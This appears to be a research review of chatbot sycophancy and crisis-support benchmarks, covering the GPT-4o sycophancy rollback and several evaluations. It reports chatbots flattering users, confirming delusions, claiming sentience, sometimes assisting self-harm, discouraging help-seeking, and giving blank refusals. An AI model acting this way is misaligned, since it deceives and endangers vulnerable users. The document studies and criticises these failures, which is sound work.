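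There is good evidence that people misjudge how impartial sycophantic chatbots are. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues called the chatbot objective, fair or honest about as often when it was sycophantic as when it wasn't. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found a stronger effect in conversations about politics. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants gave their views on issues such as gun control and then talked to an ordinary, a validating or a disagreeable chatbot. They saw the validating chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeable one as highly biased. Brief conversations with the validating chatbot left people with more extreme and more certain opinions.

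Rathje and colleagues also found that the chatbot's validation made it more enjoyable, while its one-sided selection of facts made people's attitudes more extreme. People could enjoy the validation without noticing that the facts were one-sided.

But mistaken judgement can't fully explain people's preferences. In the choice study by Ibrahim and colleagues, nearly half of participants preferred one of the two versions that didn't take their side. People who picked the challenging version more often cited objectivity, while those who picked the sycophantic one more often cited feeling understood. Many participants apparently noticed a difference between the chatbots and disagreed about which quality they wanted.

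An arena operator could try to reduce sycophancy by asking voters to choose the more honest reply. This might influence voters who recognise flattery and enjoy it anyway. It would do little to change the votes of those who take agreement as a sign of objectivity, and might even strengthen their preference for the sycophantic reply.

### From experiments to arena votes

Most participants in the experiments discussed something that mattered to them or on which they had taken a position. Many arena prompts are greetings, puzzles or requests for code, which give a chatbot no view to agree with. In Arena's records, one reply was more agreeable than the other in only about 11% of battles, and the more agreeable reply won 66% of those. If a model always gave the more agreeable reply in those battles, won at that rate and broke even in the rest, it would win 51.8% overall, a lead of only about 12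 rating points.

The models in an arena also differ less in sycophancy than the chatbots in most of these experiments. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and none was as one-sided as the more sycophantic chatbot in their experiment. If approval levels off around the current norm, a developer would gain few votes by making a model more sycophantic but could lose many by making it much less so.

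None of these experiments showed the same person two answers to one message and asked which was better, so it is less clear how reading replies side by side changes the preference. Most participants rated a chatbot without seeing what another would have told them. The choice study comes closest to an arena battle, but its participants held three separate conversations about their own problems and then chose which chatbot to keep talking to. An arena voter can see that one reply mentions a risk and the other leaves it out, which might expose the flattery but could also make the more critical reply seem cold.

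People in distress differ even more from the participants, who were paid adults, nearly all of them in the United States. Cheng and colleagues also deliberately chose fairly minor conflicts to avoid upsetting participants. In one respect, though, messages from people in distress are more like those in the experiments than like typical arena prompts, because they are personal and often state a belief that a reply can support or question. Someone might write that their family would be better off without them, or that the neighbours are sending them signals. That person might prefer feeling understood even more strongly than someone discussing a quarrel or a savings plan, or might be relieved by calm disagreement.

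## What happened when chatbots were tuned to user approval

Researchers deliberately made a model sycophantic in the experiments on agreeable chatbots, but OpenAI made ChatGPT sycophantic by accident in April 2025, when about 500 million people were using it every week. One suspected cause was a new training signal based on users' ratings.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates its models. In the last stage of training, the model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the training program makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals reflect, for example, whether a reply is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

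The April update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes the update as a whole weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a user proposes a risky plan and the model drafts two replies. The primary signal gives 0.8 to a reply that points out the risk and 0.6 to one that praises the plan. The thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal makes up a fraction *w* of the total, the scores are

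cautious reply = 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.8 − 0.3*w*

flattering reply = 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

The cautious reply scores higher when *w* is below one third. Above that, training favours the flattering reply, even though neither signal's score for either reply has changed.

Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are one of several suspected causes. The update also changed how the model used memory and added newer data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

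### Why the tests did not stop the release

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests, has experienced staff talk to the model, and gives the new version to a small number of users. It compares the versions on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies shown side by side, and usage patterns. The side-by-side choice is close to an arena battle, but it takes place inside the product.

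The automated tests looked good, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI published no figures and did not say whether all three measures improved. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI checked answers to questions about suicide and health, but the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users.

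OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' doubts. It began releasing the new version on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday, OpenAI had seen enough of this behaviour to change the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It published a first statement late on 29 April, according to VentureBeat (2025), and the longer account on 2 May.

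A model can evidently do well with users even if its developer decides a few days later that its behavior is unsafe. But the test users may have liked the other changes rather than the sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann found that extra sycophancy slightly lowered ratings, while a better model raised them. User feedback also seems to have helped expose the problem, since it was one of the signals OpenAI monitored that weekend.

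OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to treat behaviour problems, including those of personality and deception, as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and the user comparisons look good. OpenAI also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an optional trial phase for some updates. It acknowledged that people were increasingly asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus of its work.

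### How users rated conversations that could harm them

Long-term satisfaction is a better target only if people come to notice when a chatbot has misled them. Ratings of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, offer some evidence on this. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to act against their own values. The paper calls this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows whether the harm occurred.

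Another Claude model rated each conversation on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard with only four levels. The researchers then applied the same method to more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025.

The table combines the two samples. The frequencies come from Anthropic's summary of the study, and the ratings are relative to the average for all rated conversations.

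| Type of distortion | Severe potential | Ratings where the potential was moderate or severe | Ratings where it seemed to have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs, such as confirmation of a delusion | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements, such as a verdict on whether a partner is "toxic" | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Actions, such as a complete script for a breakup message | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

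Users therefore tended to approve of conversations that could harm them. The pattern appeared in every subject area, so higher ratings for conversations about relationships can't alone explain it. But each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

The last column compares different conversations, not the same people before and after they acted. The comparison is also partly circular, because the researchers identified harmful actions partly from expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me", and people who regret following a chatbot's advice are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. They also identified false beliefs partly from remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which tend to come from satisfied users.

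Satisfied users with false beliefs are a serious problem for any developer who relies on user approval. Some of these users had ended relationships or confronted people they believed were conspiring against them, and most said they still held their beliefs instead of expressing regret. They might give another favourable rating if asked again a month later.

The study also found severe vulnerability, which includes acute crises and immediate threats to safety, in about 1 in 300 conversations. That rate is between the 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 assumed in the earlier illustrations, although people may bring different problems to Claude in private than to an arena. Disempowerment potential was more common when users were more vulnerable.

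In one group of severe cases, Claude repeatedly endorsed users' claims that someone was stalking or spying on them, using words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Users asked "am I crazy?" and treated each answer as further proof. These conversations typically lasted 30, 50 or more exchanges, far longer than most arena battles. Most of the conversations that could distort users' beliefs got worse as they went on, so a vote after the first reply would miss much of the danger.

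### Whether preference training has to make this worse

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model used in training, similar to the reward model behind Arena's AutoEval, would favour disempowering replies. They took 360 artificial conversations in which a user invited such a reply, for example by asking the chatbot to decide for them, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. The preference model then picked the reply it rated highest from groups of increasing size.

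The share of disempowering replies among the winners barely changed as the number of candidates grew. It would have risen if the preference model had favoured such replies. This preference model was trained to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may have partly offset the effect of users' approval. OpenAI's account also suggests that the outcome depends on what developers combine with user ratings. But the preference model did not reliably steer Claude away from disempowering replies either, and the program that classified the replies was inconsistent.

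A reply that is disempowering under this definition is not always bad. In one example, a user overwhelmed by work who hadn't eaten asked the chatbot to "just decide for me". The preference model favoured a reply that told the user to stop and eat immediately over one that gave much the same advice but left the decision to the user. Sharma and colleagues accept that in an acute crisis, immediate safety should come before encouraging people to make their own choices. A preference for firm instructions could therefore help some users in distress and harm others.

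### The chat logs of 19 people

The Anthropic study covers many conversations but can't follow a person from one to the next. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) followed 19 people across 4,761 conversations, containing 391,562 messages. The participants or their families had reported psychological harm from a chatbot. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

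The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up a list of 28 codes for things that the users or chatbots did.

| Category | Number of codes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 6 | The chatbot affirms the user's views, gives them grand significance or dismisses contrary evidence |
| Relationship | 4 | The user or chatbot expresses friendship or romantic interest |
| Self-harm and violence | 8 | The user expresses suicidal thoughts, or the chatbot discourages or assists self-harm |
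| Delusional content | 8 | The chatbot claims to have feelings, or either side endorses an implausible belief |
| Mental health | 2 | The user mentions isolation or a diagnosis |

Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored how well each code fitted each message, using the three previous messages as context. On a sample of 560 messages, it agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. Agreement varied greatly between codes and was close to chance on whether the chatbot had misrepresented its abilities.

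Moore and colleagues report that more than 80% of chatbot messages showed at least one sign of sycophancy in one passage, and more than 70% in another. Both figures probably overstate how often the chatbots validated something harmful, because one of the six codes for sycophancy covers restating what the user said to show understanding, which counsellors also do. That code applied to 36.3% of chatbot messages. More troublingly, the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. They also claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2%.

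Two researchers checked every message that Gemini had flagged for suicidal thoughts and confirmed 69. In the messages that followed, the chatbot acknowledged the person's feelings in about two thirds of cases and discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in slightly more than half. It encouraged or assisted self-harm in about a tenth. A user who judged the chatbot by its warmth might therefore not notice that it could also be dangerous.

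### Validation and the length of conversations

Moore and colleagues also measured how many messages followed each coded message in a conversation. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also continued for longer after claims of sentience and statements that the user's ideas had grand significance.

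This doesn't show that romantic messages kept people talking. The calculation adjusted for how far through the conversation each message came. A message halfway through a 200-message conversation has 100 messages after it, while one halfway through a 20-message conversation has 10, so the method mostly compares long conversations with short ones. Moore and colleagues recognise that romantic messages might prolong conversations, or might appear only after people have been talking for a long time.

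Many of the study's participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and some had already appeared in news reports. The researchers excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions. They had no comparison group of unharmed users and no medical records to show who was already ill. The study can therefore describe what happened in severe cases, but not how common such cases are or whether the chatbots flattered these people more than other users.

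### Three signals that reward different behaviour

An arena vote, a thumbs-up and continued use can all look like signs that people like a chatbot, but they record different things.

| Signal | What the person does | What the signal leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Arena vote | Chooses between two replies, usually after one exchange | Everything that happens after the vote |
| Thumbs-up | Approves of a reply in their own conversation | People who press neither button |
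| Continued use | Sends another message or comes back later | Why the person returned |

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his colleagues are secretly watching him. The chatbot's developer tests several versions, keeps the one with the best result and repeats the process.

If the developer uses arena votes, the version that makes the better first impression wins. Arena's records suggest that longer, well-organised and confident answers have an advantage, and that replies ending with a question usually lose. Repeated selection would therefore tend to favour a full explanation of workplace surveillance over a short reply that asks the user how long he has felt this way and whether he has slept.

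With thumbs ratings, the man sees only one answer, so he can't compare it with another to see what it left out. The ratings also come only from people who feel strongly enough to press a button. If 5 people in 100 are delighted and press thumbs-up, and the other 95 press nothing, including 60 who are uneasy, the recorded approval rate is 100%. A version that emphatically tells him he is right could do very well on this measure.

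Continued use counts the silent users too, but it doesn't distinguish between their reasons for returning. The man may write again because the chatbot helped, because it made him more anxious or because he has nobody else to talk to. A version that remembers his suspicions and offers to examine more evidence would keep him there longer than one that persuades him to call his sister and go to bed. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, a Reddit user with anxiety similarly describes a chatbot that supplied statistics about illnesses without question and then offered more, which kept the person worrying. By a rough keyword count, about 1.4% of the discussion in that study concerned addiction.

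These signals often agree, since a chatbot that gives accurate and useful answers can win votes, earn thumbs-ups and bring people back. They are more likely to conflict when the best reply is unwelcome or ends the conversation. Moore and colleagues note that chatbot companies often say they don't optimise for time spent. Optimising for approval may still increase it, though, if people spend more time with a chatbot that validates them.

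### Whether arena votes predict engagement

In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the sycophantic chatbot scored higher on both preference and intention to return, which suggests that the two can rise together. But people who say they would return may not do so.

OpenAI's comparison before the GPT-4o release recorded side-by-side choices, thumbs ratings and usage. Those data could show how closely the three measures agree, but the company reported only that the users seemed to like the model. Moore and colleagues had long records of use but no votes, and Sharma and colleagues had ratings without records of who came back. None of these studies measured both arena votes and later use of the same models. A direct test would randomly assign people to models with different arena scores and record how often they return over several months. Arena's own battles can't serve as this test because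 the models change after every vote.

### Randomised studies of prolonged use

Loneliness may lead people to use chatbots as well as result from using them, so observing heavy users can't show what heavy use does to them. The three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning participants to chatbots at random. The sycophantic chatbot slightly reduced participants' satisfaction with their real social interactions. It also made them more willing to bring it their personal problems, which could be an early sign of dependence or simply of trust.

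Sharma and colleagues cite two other randomised trials of sustained use, by Kirk and colleagues (2025) and Luettgau and colleagues (2025). Neither found a discernible long-term benefit to psychosocial health or well-being. The title of the Luettgau paper states that people readily follow personal advice from AI. People can therefore act on a chatbot's advice without being better off. However, a lack of benefit is not evidence that the chatbots made anyone lonelier or more dependent.

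## How chatbots perform in clinician-designed tests of distress

Votes, thumbs ratings and return visits depend on what users like. In a clinician-designed test, mental-health professionals decide beforehand what a good reply to a person in distress should contain, and researchers measure how much of that each chatbot's replies include. The users are fictional, so a bad reply harms no one.

### What good crisis support requires

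*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a chatbot should do when someone reveals thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot should recognise the danger, even if the person only hints at it, and respond with care but without agreeing that the situation is hopeless. It should de-escalate by offering steps that lower the person's distress now, and direct them to suitable human help, such as a local crisis line, the emergency services or someone they trust.

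Many earlier safety tests counted a refusal as the safe result. Refusing makes sense when someone asks for instructions for self-harm, but a refusal alone gives the person no help with the problem. Rein and colleagues cite research suggesting that clinically inadequate refusals discourage people from seeking help. A good reply can decline the dangerous part of a request and still do everything else on the list.

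A chatbot can also withdraw from a conversation without refusing to answer. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2026) found that the language model OLMo-2-32b became less likely to invite further conversation as a user showed more signs of suicide risk, which is the opposite of clinical best practice.

In the DistressBench tests, the final reply from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was blank in 7.5% of attempts. The rate was 34.2% in conversations with a pattern of escalating agitation, but only 0.8% in those about planning suicide. A filter probably caused the blanks, though Rein and colleagues couldn't tell whether it belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to access the model. People who use the Claude app may never encounter it. Under a scoring system that counts refusals as safe, every blank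 reply would have received full marks.

### How DistressBench scores a reply

DistressBench was made by a team at Scale AI, which also publishes the SEAL Showdown preference ranking. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of its 718 English conversations. The user sends one message in 299 of them and three in nearly all the others. The conversations cover 23 kinds of crisis, including suicide planning, self-injury, psychosis and grief, and 209 of the invented users are under 18.

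Each conversation has its own checklist of 6 to 20 criteria, which a reply either meets or misses. Clinicians gave each criterion a weight from 1 to 20 according to its importance in that conversation. A language model drafted most of the checklists from the clinicians' notes, but the clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria and added 1,731 of their own. The score for one reply is

S = (*w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*m*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ)

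where *w* is the weight of a criterion and *m* is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if not. The next table applies the formula to two replies to someone who has a plan for suicide and the means at home. The criteria and weights are invented.

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the risk of suicide | 18 | Met | Met |
| Acknowledges the person's pain | 12 | Met | Met |
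| Suggests a way to put the means out of reach | 15 | Missed | Met |
| Gives the number of a crisis line | 18 | Met | Met |
| Says that the chatbot is not a clinician | 4 | Missed | Met |
| Contains nothing harmful | 13 | Met | Missed |
| **Score** | 80 | 61/80 = 76% | 67/80 = 84% |

Reply B scores higher even though it contains something harmful, because the formula lets good features offset bad ones. A high average therefore doesn't rule out a dangerous sentence, so the results for each type of criterion matter as much as the total.

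A model answers each of the 718 conversations three times, and its overall score is its average across all of them. Three LLM judges mark every criterion, and the majority decides. They mark only the last reply in a conversation, so a crisis number that the chatbot gave earlier and didn't repeat doesn't count.

### What the 25 models did well and badly

Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 came first, meeting 88.4% of the weighted criteria. The median model met 71.4%, and the public version of Llama 4 Maverick came last with 41.2%. Reference answers prepared by clinicians scored 98.7%, but the clinicians could see the checklists as they worked, so their score shows that a reply can meet the criteria but doesn't measure how well a clinician would do without preparation.

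Only 11 of the 24 gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were larger than chance could explain, and seven models with scores between 71.2% and 73.6% could not be statistically distinguished. One of the judges is a Meta model, but Rein and colleagues found that it had not favoured Meta's Muse Spark. A panel of three other judges produced the same top five in the same order.

| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
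|---|---|---|
| Avoid shaming or lecturing | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Contain nothing harmful | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the distress and its type | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Give suitable crisis resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalate | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Say that it is not a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |

Models were good at avoiding harm but much less good at taking useful action. Disclaimers, in the bottom row, matter least. The drafting program put one in every checklist, but clinicians cut their weight to about 5%. Leaving them out raises scores by at most 3.9 points and doesn't change the models' order. De-escalation is the more serious weakness. Several models met over 85% of the criteria for compassion but under half of those for de-escalation, so they sounded kind but gave the person little to do.

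Replies also scored about the same on average when the user was acting on self-harm (71.9%) as when the user was planning it (70.0%). Few replies met every criterion at any stage. Muse Spark 1.2 did so in 40.4% of conversations, and the median model did so in 2.3%.

### Recognising a crisis without completing the response

Rein and colleagues examined the 36,337 scored conversations in which a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis. In 12,824 of them (35.3%), the model's final reply missed at least one criterion about crisis resources. This failure rate ranged from 15.9% for the best model to 69.6% for the worst.

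This does not mean that a third of these users got no help. In a random sample of 200 such conversations, the researchers looked for any encouragement to contact a crisis line, emergency services, a professional or a trusted person.

| What the chatbot offered | Share of the 200 conversations |
|---|---|
| Some route to human help | 94.5% |
| Some route in the final reply | 82.0% |
| A crisis line or emergency service | 77.0% |
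| No route adequate to the danger | 8.0% |
| No route at all | 5.5% |

The 5.5% figure has a margin of error from 3.1% to 9.6%. If the sample is typical, about 2% of recognised crises ended without any route to human help (5.5% of 35.3%). Most of the other failures were incomplete or generic advice, such as "talk to someone you trust" where the checklist required a specific service or a safety step. In about a fifth of the sampled conversations with several messages, the chatbot had suggested help earlier but left it out of the last reply. The marking rule is strict, because a person could still scroll up to find the suggestion, but someone whose danger has increased may need to hear it again.

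### Longer replies score higher

Longer replies tend to do better in this test, as they do in arena votes, though for a different reason. Extra text gives a reply more chances to meet a criterion and doesn't lower the score unless it is harmful or condescending. Among replies to the same conversation, the correlation between length and score was 0.43. Muse Spark 1.2 typically wrote 747 words, compared with 320 for the median model and 111 for Llama 4 Maverick.

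Rein and colleagues compared replies to the same conversation to estimate how much scores rise with the logarithm of the word count, then subtracted that amount. This linear adjustment lowered Muse Spark 1.2 from 88.4% to 77.7%, moving it from first place to seventh. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra moved into first place with 80.7%.

The length adjustment probably overcorrects, because a safety plan or a crisis number needs words. The unadjusted ranking is too lenient on long replies, since a person in a panic may not get through 747 words and the checklists have no general penalty for length. Short replies don't explain the missed resource steps, because the failure rate after recognition was 36.5% for the shortest quarter of replies and 33.7% for the longest.

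### Which replies the models choose

A model might omit a step because it can't detect whether a reply includes the step, or because it rates replies without it more highly. Rein and colleagues tested both explanations on 22 of the models. They showed each model one of its own replies that had failed a criterion, alongside the clinicians' reply, which met it. The model had to pick the better reply without being told the criterion or which reply was its own. In a separate condition, they gave the model the criterion and asked which reply met it.

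The models could usually identify the reply that met the criterion but did not choose it as the better message. This pattern accounted for 85.0% of the weight they had lost on the tested criteria, while failure to tell which reply met the criterion accounted for only 4.1%. Overall, they picked the clinicians' reply 10.4% of the time.

Style explains part of this. When the alternative came from another chatbot that had met the same criterion, models picked it 34.0% of the time. Length also had some influence, but models still chose their own reply in 92.8% of pairs when the two replies were within 20% of each other in length. The models also gave reasons about content. When the missing step was a crisis resource, 39.4% of the explanations argued that leaving it out was right. That may sometimes be true, because a hotline number can feel like a brush-off to someone who is sad but safe. The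 experiment can't show whether the models or the clinicians had the better standard, or why the models left the steps out.

A language model that replaces human voters and simply picks the better of two replies may favour one that clinicians consider incomplete. The same model is much more useful as a judge when it has a clinician's criterion to apply.

### Twenty exchanges with a deployed product

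DistressBench tests models through a programming interface, which may lack the character settings, memory and filters of a consumer app. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested the public products in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*. Most of the team works at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. Their test, MIRROR-Eval, has six invented users, from a girl of 13 to a widow of 68. Each user has two versions, one thinking about suicide and one planning it. A language model played each version in ten 20-turn conversations with each of eight chatbots, for 960 conversations in total.

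Four of the chatbots were companions, which people use for friendship or role-play. These were Replika and three Character.AI characters (a best friend, a bully and a therapist). The others were general assistants. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 labelled every reply for nine harmful and seven protective behaviours. The harmful ones included validating a harmful belief and presenting the chatbot as a substitute for professional care.

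| Chatbot | Fully recognised the risk | Five or more harmful labels in a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Companions (range of the four) | 44–58% | 77–93% |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 10% |

Grok recognised the risk almost as often as Claude, yet eight times as many of its conversations had five or more harmful labels. In one, the simulated widow said she sometimes wished to die. Grok's reply was attentive and warm, but it steered her away from people who could help. It treated the wish as natural, declined to suggest a doctor and offered to keep her company at any hour.

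The companion chatbots could be similarly warm. When users were planning suicide, the companions referred them to crisis help in 17.9% of conversations, compared with 96.7% for the general assistants. The companions' harmful behaviour also increased at this stage. Replika's average rose from 6 harmful labels per conversation to 18, while GPT-5.5's fell from 3.0 to 1.3.

Even Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 had at least one harmful label in nearly half of their conversations. Errors by the judge, GPT-5.4, could explain much of that figure, because they add up over 20 replies. If it wrongly labelled 3% of harmless replies as harmful, about 46% of safe conversations would contain at least one harmful label (1 − 0.97²⁰). Such errors are much less likely to explain five or more harmful labels in one conversation.

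### How risk builds up over a conversation

A reply that suits most people can be bad for someone with a particular condition. For example, a person with obsessive-compulsive disorder who fears contamination may ask whether a door handle is safe. Reassurance brings relief, but the relief makes it more tempting to ask again, so the checking continues. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) named this pattern in the title of their paper, *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, and built a test called SIM-VAIL to look for it. *Nature Medicine* published the final version of the paper in August 2026.

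SIM-VAIL combines five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as agreement with a belief or permission to do something risky. Each of the 30 resulting users had three conversations with each of nine models, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges each. Psychiatrists selected 13 aspects of mental-health risk and quality of support, and an LLM judge scored every exchange from 1 to 10 on each aspect.

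Risk was highest for users with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder. It tended to rise as conversations went on, most steeply in mania and psychosis, though in some conversations it rose and then fell. A single-message test would miss much of this.

Rising risk does not prove there is a loop. A reviewer of the published version, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), pointed out that a model might escalate whatever the user says. The researchers responded by testing what happened when they replaced one concerning reply early in a conversation. The later exchanges became safer, according to the University of Oxford, where part of the team works. An early mistake can therefore affect the rest of a conversation, at least when a language model plays the user.

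DistressBench provides less evidence about whether models do worse as conversations get longer. Models scored 74.2% on single messages and 68.5% on conversations with several, but the longer conversations may have been harder for reasons other than length. DistressBench also collected 20 much longer conversations, of about 40 exchanges each, in which trained testers tried to make Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite misbehave. They succeeded in 18, most often by drawing it into sycophancy. These conversations show that such failures are possible under sustained pressure, but not how common they are or when they begin.

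### Distress behind an ordinary request

Most users in these tests talk about how they feel, but someone in danger may instead ask a chatbot to help write a goodbye letter. Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, included such requests in a test with more than 50,000 simulated conversations. Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that the test covered 77 model versions.

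Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that current leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions. But most were too willing to help with farewell notes and creative writing about suicide, even for users who had shown clear signs of distress. Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios that models are not good at noticing such signs and will "still help with the task". Models that often recognize distress in conversations about feelings may therefore recognize it less often when the user is asking for help with a task.

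### Checking an automated judge against clinicians

Clinicians can't read 50,000 conversations, so all these projects rely on language models for scoring. For VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, researchers checked this scoring against clinicians' judgment. They first had experienced clinicians separately rate the same simulated conversations using one scoring guide. If the clinicians had disagreed widely, their ratings could not have served as a standard. The researchers then derived a reference rating from the clinicians' ratings and compared the language model's ratings with it. They also compared different language models as judges and examined how realistic the simulated users were.

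The other tests went through parts of this procedure. In the table, kappa measures agreement beyond chance and can't be compared directly with a correlation.

| What the experts judged | Experts with one another | LLM judge with experts |
|---|---|---|
| DistressBench: whether a reply met a criterion (3 clinicians) | Kappa 0.64 | Kappa 0.73 |
| DistressBench: whether a single reply was safe (same 3) | Kappa 0.03 | Not used |
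| SIM-VAIL: how concerning a reply was (27 clinicians) | Correlation 0.41 | Correlation 0.49 |
| MIRROR-Eval: whether the definitions were right (6 experts) | Mostly agreed | Not checked |

Clinicians agreed more on specific questions than on general ones. They gave the same verdict on 89.5% of the criteria about crisis resources, where they only had to look for particular content, but on 75.1% of those about recognizing distress. Rein and colleagues attribute the difference to their own guidelines, which did not specify whether a chatbot had to name the danger or could show recognition by acting on it. When the same clinicians rated whether individual messages were safe, their agreement was barely above chance, and the researchers dropped those ratings from their results.

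The judges agreed with clinicians slightly more than clinicians agreed with one another. But DistressBench uses the majority verdict of three judges, which evens out the kind of individual quirks that remain in each clinician's ratings, so the result doesn't show that a language model is a better clinician. The correlation of 0.49 between judges and clinicians also leaves about three quarters of the variation in clinicians' ratings unexplained.

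Good agreement on a checklist does not show that replies meeting it provide good care. Replies that the DistressBench clinicians said they would send met 66.5% of the criteria, and those they would not send met 58.2%. The difference is in the expected direction but small, and the clinicians disagreed so much about which replies they would send that it is weak evidence either way about whether the checklist measures good care.

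### Where the tests agree about models

The tests agree most on what chatbots do badly. Risk detection was the strongest area in VERA-MH as well. Rein and colleagues cite a study of ten general-purpose models in which none scored above 30 out of 100 for guiding the user to human care. DistressBench showed the same weakness, but its median score for crisis resources was 70.3%. The two tests use different scales, so their scores can't be compared directly.

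The tests partly agree about individual models. Grok 4 had the highest concern scores in SIM-VAIL, and Grok 4.3 was the most harmful general assistant in MIRROR-Eval. DistressBench did not include Grok. A Claude model did best in both SIM-VAIL and MIRROR-Eval, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 also played the users in SIM-VAIL, and one reviewer observed that Claude, as a judge, rated its own replies as less concerning than GPT-5.2 rated them.

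Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were tested in both DistressBench and MIRROR-Eval. Their DistressBench scores, 68.0% and 68.8%, were statistically indistinguishable. In MIRROR-Eval, 36% of Gemini's conversations received five or more harmful labels, compared with 10% of Claude's. The chatbot products may differ from the models available through the programming interface, but the tests also measure different things. DistressBench mostly rewards useful steps in one final reply, while MIRROR-Eval counts harmful behaviour over 20 turns. A chatbot can leave out helpful steps without doing anything harmful, and it can give a crisis number and endorse a harmful belief in the same reply.

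Both SIM-VAIL and Transluce's test found that newer models were generally safer, except for Grok in SIM-VAIL. All nine models in SIM-VAIL are older than the current ones, so its results are better evidence about how risk develops than about which product to choose today.

### What simulated users cannot show

The 27 clinicians who reviewed SIM-VAIL rated the realism of its simulated messages at 4.14 out of 5 on average. But a realistic user must also react to the chatbot. In DistressBench, the user's next message is the same whatever the chatbot has just written, so the user can't calm down, take offence or leave.

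Users played by a language model react to the chatbot's replies, but they follow instructions. The supplement to *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* includes instructions for a simulated depressed user to push the chatbot to agree that nothing will improve. This pressure is a good way to find weaknesses, but it means the results don't show how often concerning exchanges happen in ordinary use, as the University of Oxford cautions. When SIM-VAIL's simulated user ended a conversation early, the analysis in the first version filled in the missing exchanges with the last score. A reviewer worried that this could hide a later recovery.

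The invented users also represent particular populations. DistressBench is entirely in English, and the expected crisis services are American. MIRROR-Eval's users come from Singapore and use its mix of languages, including the local variety of English, which may affect some models more than others.

None of these tests can measure what happens to a person after the conversation. A reply with the right crisis number gets full credit whether or not anyone would call it, and a chatbot that scores badly might still keep someone talking through a crisis. Rein and colleagues claim no link between their scores and real harm, and write that a high score does not justify offering a model as a mental-health product. To establish such a link, researchers would have to follow consenting users after real conversations and see whether they contacted anyone, slept, or still felt the urge to hurt themselves.

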